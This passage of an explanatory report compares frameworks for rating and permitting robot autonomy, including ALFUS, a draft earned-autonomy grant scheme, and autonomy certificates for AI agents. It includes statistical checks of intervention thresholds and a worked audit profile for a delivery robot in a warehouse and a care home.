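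Each axis has its own metrics. For human independence, raters consider what share of the mission time people spend intervening, how much of the plan they prepare, how heavy their workload is, and whether they assign whole missions or control individual motors. For mission complexity, the metrics include the number of subtasks, the collaboration those subtasks require, and the knowledge the robot needs.

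The most original metric for the environment is the solution ratio, which is the number of choices the robot has divided by the number that work. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If only one of four corridors leads to the ward, the ratio is 4, and if none does, it is infinite. A wide bridge and a narrow one can both have a ratio of 1, so Huang and colleagues suggest also rating the difficulty of each solution, for instance by how much wider the bridge is than the robot.

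To rate a whole mission, raters break it down into subtasks, score each subtask on every metric, and take weighted averages of the scores up to the level of the whole mission. In an example from a planned software tool, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. The tool calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. A weighted average should divide by the total weight, 2.2, which gives 7.1. With these weights, the tool's formula would turn two scores of 10 into 11, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Huang and colleagues had not settled how to choose weights and advised using only zero and one for now.

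### Why few people used it

ALFUS's vocabulary seems to have spread further than its scoring. By 2007, ASTM International standards and a Pentagon safety guide had adopted or cited its terms. But Huang and colleagues were still asking basic questions about the scores, such as whether to measure workload by screens, mouse clicks or how long an operator can look away. They also warned that rating a robot by all its missions in all conditions might take "an enormous amount of effort".

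The roboticlab.eu course page *Autonomy levels* lists several things ALFUS lacks, including a standard way to break down tasks and standard scoring scales. Without these, competing companies could score the same robot differently. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) reports a test of ten frameworks, including ALFUS, on six drones. Only four frameworks could classify all six drones. Only one did so without ambiguity, and it could not tell a drone that worked unsupervised from one that a person flew by remote control.

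Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, thought ALFUS had a strong theoretical basis but was "somewhat impractical". They adapted it to score seven small drones on indoor tests, such as flying down corridors and taking off from a slope. They lacked data on human independence, so they assumed the lowest level, full teleoperation, for every drone. Their final formula combined only the other two axes. The drones scored from 0.77 to 0.95 for overall autonomy, where 1 is the highest possible, even though the researchers had assumed that a person was flying each one.

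The ranking also compares drones that were scored on different numbers of tests. Drone F came first with 0.95, but it was scored on only two tests, taking off and landing. Drone A had perfect scores on both of those tests and on two others, but its overall score was 0.85 because it scored lower on two more. A buyer who saw only the overall scores would wrongly choose Drone F.

### What happens when the scores are added up

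Huang and colleagues give three sets of levels that all add up to 15.

| Mission | Environment | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The robot in the second row does a simple task with little help, while the one in the third does a complicated task in an easy environment. Neither could necessarily do the other's job. The working group generally thought that a single index oversimplified autonomy.

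Huang's slides, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, describe ways to combine the metrics for mission complexity. Adding the scores is simple, but a total level of 7 may hide very poor response times. Taking the lowest score avoids this but can force developers to spend money improving things that hardly matter. A hybrid method adds the scores within each category and then takes the lowest category total. For safety, the lowest score is usually the better guide, because excellent route planning does not compensate for a stop button that fails.

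### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Levels of Earned Autonomy is a draft scheme from Wybe Labs, which invited comments until 30 November 2026. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, present it as one layer of a wider system for governing robots. The scheme rates a permission, or grant, for one identified robot to do one class of task at one site. A robot can therefore hold a generous grant in a warehouse and a restrictive one in a care home, even if it is equally capable in both.

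| Dimension | Grades | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (no supervision or restrictions) | No robot can currently qualify for A5 |
| Human contact | C0 none; C1 near people; C2 physical help; C3 clinical care | C2 allows at most A2, with live supervision; C3 allows at most A1 |
| Environment | E0 industrial; E1 certified institution; E2 private home | Evidence from a lower class does not count in a higher one |
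| Learning | LM0 frozen; LM1 controlled updates; LM2 learns on site; LM3 learns from a fleet | LM0 and LM1 allow at most A4; LM2 allows A3; LM3 usually allows A2 |
| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended or revoked | Depends on the robot's continuing record |

When a robot's ratings on several scales set different caps, the strictest cap applies. For example, frozen software alone would allow A4, but a robot with frozen software that helps residents out of their chairs can have A2 at most. This rule applies Huang's lowest-score method to permissions.

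When something unexpected happens, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. A minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. If the robot's record falls below the required standard, the grant is automatically suspended and reduced by one level of autonomy. Eide and Holt do not explain whether the robot may keep working at the lower level during the suspension.

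Automatic suspension is the scheme's best feature, since a manager with meals to deliver has a reason to delay a suspension. But it still depends on somebody recording the near miss. The site operator and a named responsible person issue the grant, so the organisation that wants to keep the robot running may also decide what counts as an incident. An auditor should compare the robot's incident log with the site's accident book and ask the night staff what they remember.

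### How much 400 hours can prove

To move from provisional to earned status at level A3 in a care home, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow the required steps in at least 98 percent of unexpected situations and have no unresolved injury or near miss. Eide and Holt describe these figures as proposals that have not been empirically validated.

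A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs help much more often could also have only one in that time by chance. If interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of this.

1. If a robot's true rate would produce m interventions in 400 hours on average, the probability of seeing one or none is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m).
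2. This probability falls to 5 percent when m is about 4.74. Higher rates would make such a good result rarer still.
3. A robot with one intervention in 400 hours could therefore plausibly have a true rate of up to 4.74 / 400, or about 1.19 per 100 hours. That is almost five times the limit.
4. With no interventions at all, the probability is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3.00. To show that the rate is at most 0.25 per 100 hours, or 0.0025 per hour, the robot needs 3.00 / 0.0025, or about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

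If one intervention occurs, the robot needs about 1,900 hours. At eight hours a day, 400 hours take 50 days and 1,200 hours take 150 days.

The same formula gives the chance of passing for robots with different true rates.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Average in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 94 percent |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74 percent |
| 0.50 | 2 | 41 percent |
| 1.00 | 4 | 9 percent |

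About a quarter of robots that exactly meet the standard would fail, and two in five robots that need help twice as often as it allows would pass. Repeated attempts also improve a bad robot's chances. A robot that needs help at four times the permitted rate would have a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in five separate attempts.

The threshold may still be a sensible condition for a cautious trial, but passing it doesn't prove the rate. An auditor can make this clear by writing "1 in 400 hours, true rate up to 1.19 per 100 hours" instead of "earned".

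Operators can also influence the count. Gyagenda and Roth make this criticism of California's disengagement rate, which measures how often people take over from self-driving test cars. A company can lower the rate by choosing easy routes, quiet hours or good weather. Similarly, a care home could collect most of its 400 hours at night, when the corridors are empty. The scheme counts only interventions "attributable to robot behaviour", so staff must also decide whether a robot stuck behind a badly parked wheelchair is at fault. The log should therefore include every intervention and its cause, and the hours spent in busy and empty corridors.

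### Certificates for a maximum level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a similar limit for software agents. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs all the work, an approver is involved only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only switch the agent off. An independent body would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

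Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. The home robot that waits for approval before each action could therefore receive a lower autonomy level than the same robot without the approval step, although both received the same grade on the Foundation for American Innovation's planning test.

However, their proposed test partly confuses ability with autonomy. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and a user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a required success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. A clumsy agent that never asks for permission could need a lot of help and get a low level, although it gives people no more control than a skilled one. The order of the rounds would also be dangerous for many robots. In a care home, starting with the most supervision and then reducing it would be safer.

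### Robots that change their level while working

A certificate or a grant sets a maximum level of autonomy, but the robot's actual level can vary from minute to minute. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on robots designed to vary their autonomy. In one example, a person steers a disaster-response robot remotely until the connection becomes poor, and the robot then continues by itself. It becomes more autonomous just when its supervisor can no longer stop it. That may be right in a collapsed building where somebody is trapped, but a delivery robot in a care home should usually stop when its connection becomes poor.

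Research on variable autonomy has focused on who starts a change in a robot's level of autonomy, why and when. Reinmund and colleagues found that most studies took place in simulations or artificial settings and that evidence about how people experience these robots was missing. An auditor therefore has to test whether staff notice a change rather than assume they will.

In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), people played the part of household robots and chose their own level of autonomy for each subtask. They mostly worked alone on easy subtasks, but some asked for help when they could not tell whether an object was trash. This is only weak evidence about when it makes sense for a real robot to change its level of autonomy, because people usually know when they are unsure, while a robot may not detect its own uncertainty.

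The level in a robot's manual may also differ from the level at which it operates. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), a robot may show more or less autonomy than its designers specified, and observers have had no way to measure its level in operation. An auditor can at least log each change of mode, who or what caused it, and how long the robot stayed in the new mode.

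### The delivery robot at two sites

Suppose the hospital delivery robot gets two new jobs with the same hardware and software. In a warehouse, it carries parts along marked lanes that only trained staff use. In a care home, it carries meals past residents, some of whom have dementia or use walking frames. Staff at both sites load it and name the destination, which takes 2 minutes of a 20-minute delivery.

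| Method | Warehouse | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low | High | High |
| ALFUS, human independence | 7 | 7 |
| ALFUS, mission complexity | 4 | 4 |
| ALFUS, environmental complexity | 1 | 4 |
| Levels of Earned Autonomy | A3, C0, E0, LM1, earned | A2, C1, E1, LM1, provisional |

"High" reasonably describes how the robot drives at both sites, but the care home can't tell from that rating that the robot's job there is harder. Even the ALFUS ratings involve some guesswork. People interact with the robot 10 percent of the time, which fits level 7 for human independence, but naming a destination is closer to the tactical goals of level 4.

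The sites rank in opposite orders on ALFUS and Levels of Earned Autonomy. The robot scores higher on ALFUS in the care home because it copes with a harder environment there, but its grant is more restrictive because the people there are more vulnerable. These results are compatible because ALFUS describes what a robot can do, while a grant sets what it is allowed to do. It would therefore be dangerous for a manager to treat the higher ALFUS score as permission to supervise the robot less.

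The care home grant follows Eide and Holt's example of a meal-delivery robot, which starts at A2 with A3 as the target. The warehouse grant assumes that the robot has already earned A3 there. Under their rules, even 5,000 hours in the warehouse would not count towards A3 in the care home. This is right for encounters with people, because warehouse staff don't wander into the robot's path at night as care home residents might. It seems too strict for the brakes, which should work in much the same way on a similar floor.

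### An autonomy profile with its evidence

An autonomy profile rates several aspects of autonomy and control separately, without combining them into one grade. The profile below covers both jobs. Its results are invented, but an auditor could collect all of them with the methods used in the earlier cases.

| Entry | Warehouse | Care home | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Staff choose the load and destination; the robot chooses the route | The same | Logs, checked against a day of observation |
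| Software changes | Only approved updates | The same | Version number at the start and end of the audit |
| Interventions | 2 in 1,300 hours; true rate up to 0.48 per 100 hours | 1 in 400 hours; true rate up to 1.19 per 100 hours | Robot's log, compared with staff notes |
| Person lying on the floor | Robot stopped in 20 of 20 trials | Robot stopped in 17 of 20 trials; all three failures were in dim light | Trials with a dummy |
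| Stop button | Stops within 0.5 metres at 1.2 metres per second | Stops within 0.2 metres at 0.6 metres per second | 20 timed stops at each site |
| Supervisor by day | Answered 10 of 10 alerts within a minute | Answered 9 of 10 | Unannounced alerts |
| Supervisor at night | Robot does not run | Answered 4 of 10 | Unannounced alerts |
| Lost connection | Stops in its lane | Stops, once in a fire doorway | Connection cut at 10 places |
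| Not tested | Wet floors | Evacuation; residents with walking frames | None |

An auditor can see the care home's biggest problem only by reading its entries together. The robot sometimes fails to detect a person on the floor in dim light, and its supervisor is slowest at night, when the lights are dim. An average would hide this, because the robot does well on most entries. The care home could allow deliveries by day and ban them at night until the robot passes the trials in dim light.

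To reach such decisions consistently, a buyer can set a minimum for each entry before seeing the results. Eide and Holt illustrate this with another Wybe Labs proposal, which scores a robot on eight abilities. Their imaginary care robot has a good weighted average of 857, but it gets only conditional approval because it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, where the minimum is 750.

The last row may be the most useful in an emergency. If a fire alarm sounds, staff who have read the profile will know that nobody has tested the robot in an evacuation, so they can push it out of the way without waiting to see what it does.

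### The cost of separate ratings

The main practical objection to a profile is the number of supervised hours it requires. Suppose a hospital group has ten identical delivery robots doing the same task in one building. Levels of Earned Autonomy ties each grant to one robot, so the group needs 10 × 400 = 4,000 supervised hours. If each robot does three tasks, the group needs 12,000 hours.

Pooling the robots' hours would greatly reduce the testing time. If the ten robots run the same software on the same routes, 120 hours each (15 eight-hour days) would give 1,200 hours, enough to show a rate of no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours if nobody has to intervene. Each robot would still need its own short test of brakes and sensors, because pooled hours can hide one faulty machine.

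Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, proposed a different way to save money. They objected that existing models needed extensive testing for each mission and environment, and suggested testing the robot's components and calculating a single number from the results. The delivery robot would then get the same number in the warehouse and the care home. That number might help a buyer compare two robots in a catalogue, but it wouldn't help them decide whether either should run at night.

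### Whether raters agree

Separate ratings also give auditors more chances to disagree. Published figures on agreement come from related tasks, not from audits of working robots.

| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) | How much 20 people delegated to AI, on five levels | Two coders agreed exactly in 50 percent of cases and were never more than one level apart; weighted kappa 0.65 |
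| *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) | 21 groups of robot-learning methods, on two axes | Three coders; kappa 0.78 on one axis and 0.33 on the other |
| *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) | Developers' written answers about AI autonomy, on five levels | Kappa 0.94 between researchers |

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

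Disagreements accumulate across scales. In the robot-learning study, all three coders agreed on 16 of the 21 groups on one axis and 10 on the other, but they agreed on both axes for only 7 groups. Full agreement would be less common on a profile with nine entries. If two auditors had an 85 percent chance of agreeing on each entry, independently of the others, they would agree on the whole profile only 23 percent of the time.

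However, auditors can resolve a disagreement in a profile more easily, because they can see which entry caused it and repeat that test. Rating parts separately may also help them agree. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, agreement was 91 percent (kappa 0.84) on how people worked in each of four phases, but 50 percent (kappa 0.65) on the overall level of delegation. The two ratings used different categories, so this comparison is only suggestive.

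Many entries in the delivery robot's profile are counts, times and distances, which should cause fewer arguments than levels. Two auditors may differ by a tenth of a second over when the robot stopped, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a member of staff moving a chair out of its way counts as an intervention. The auditors should settle such definitions before the trials begin, rate a sample of the same recordings independently, and publish how often they agreed on each entry.
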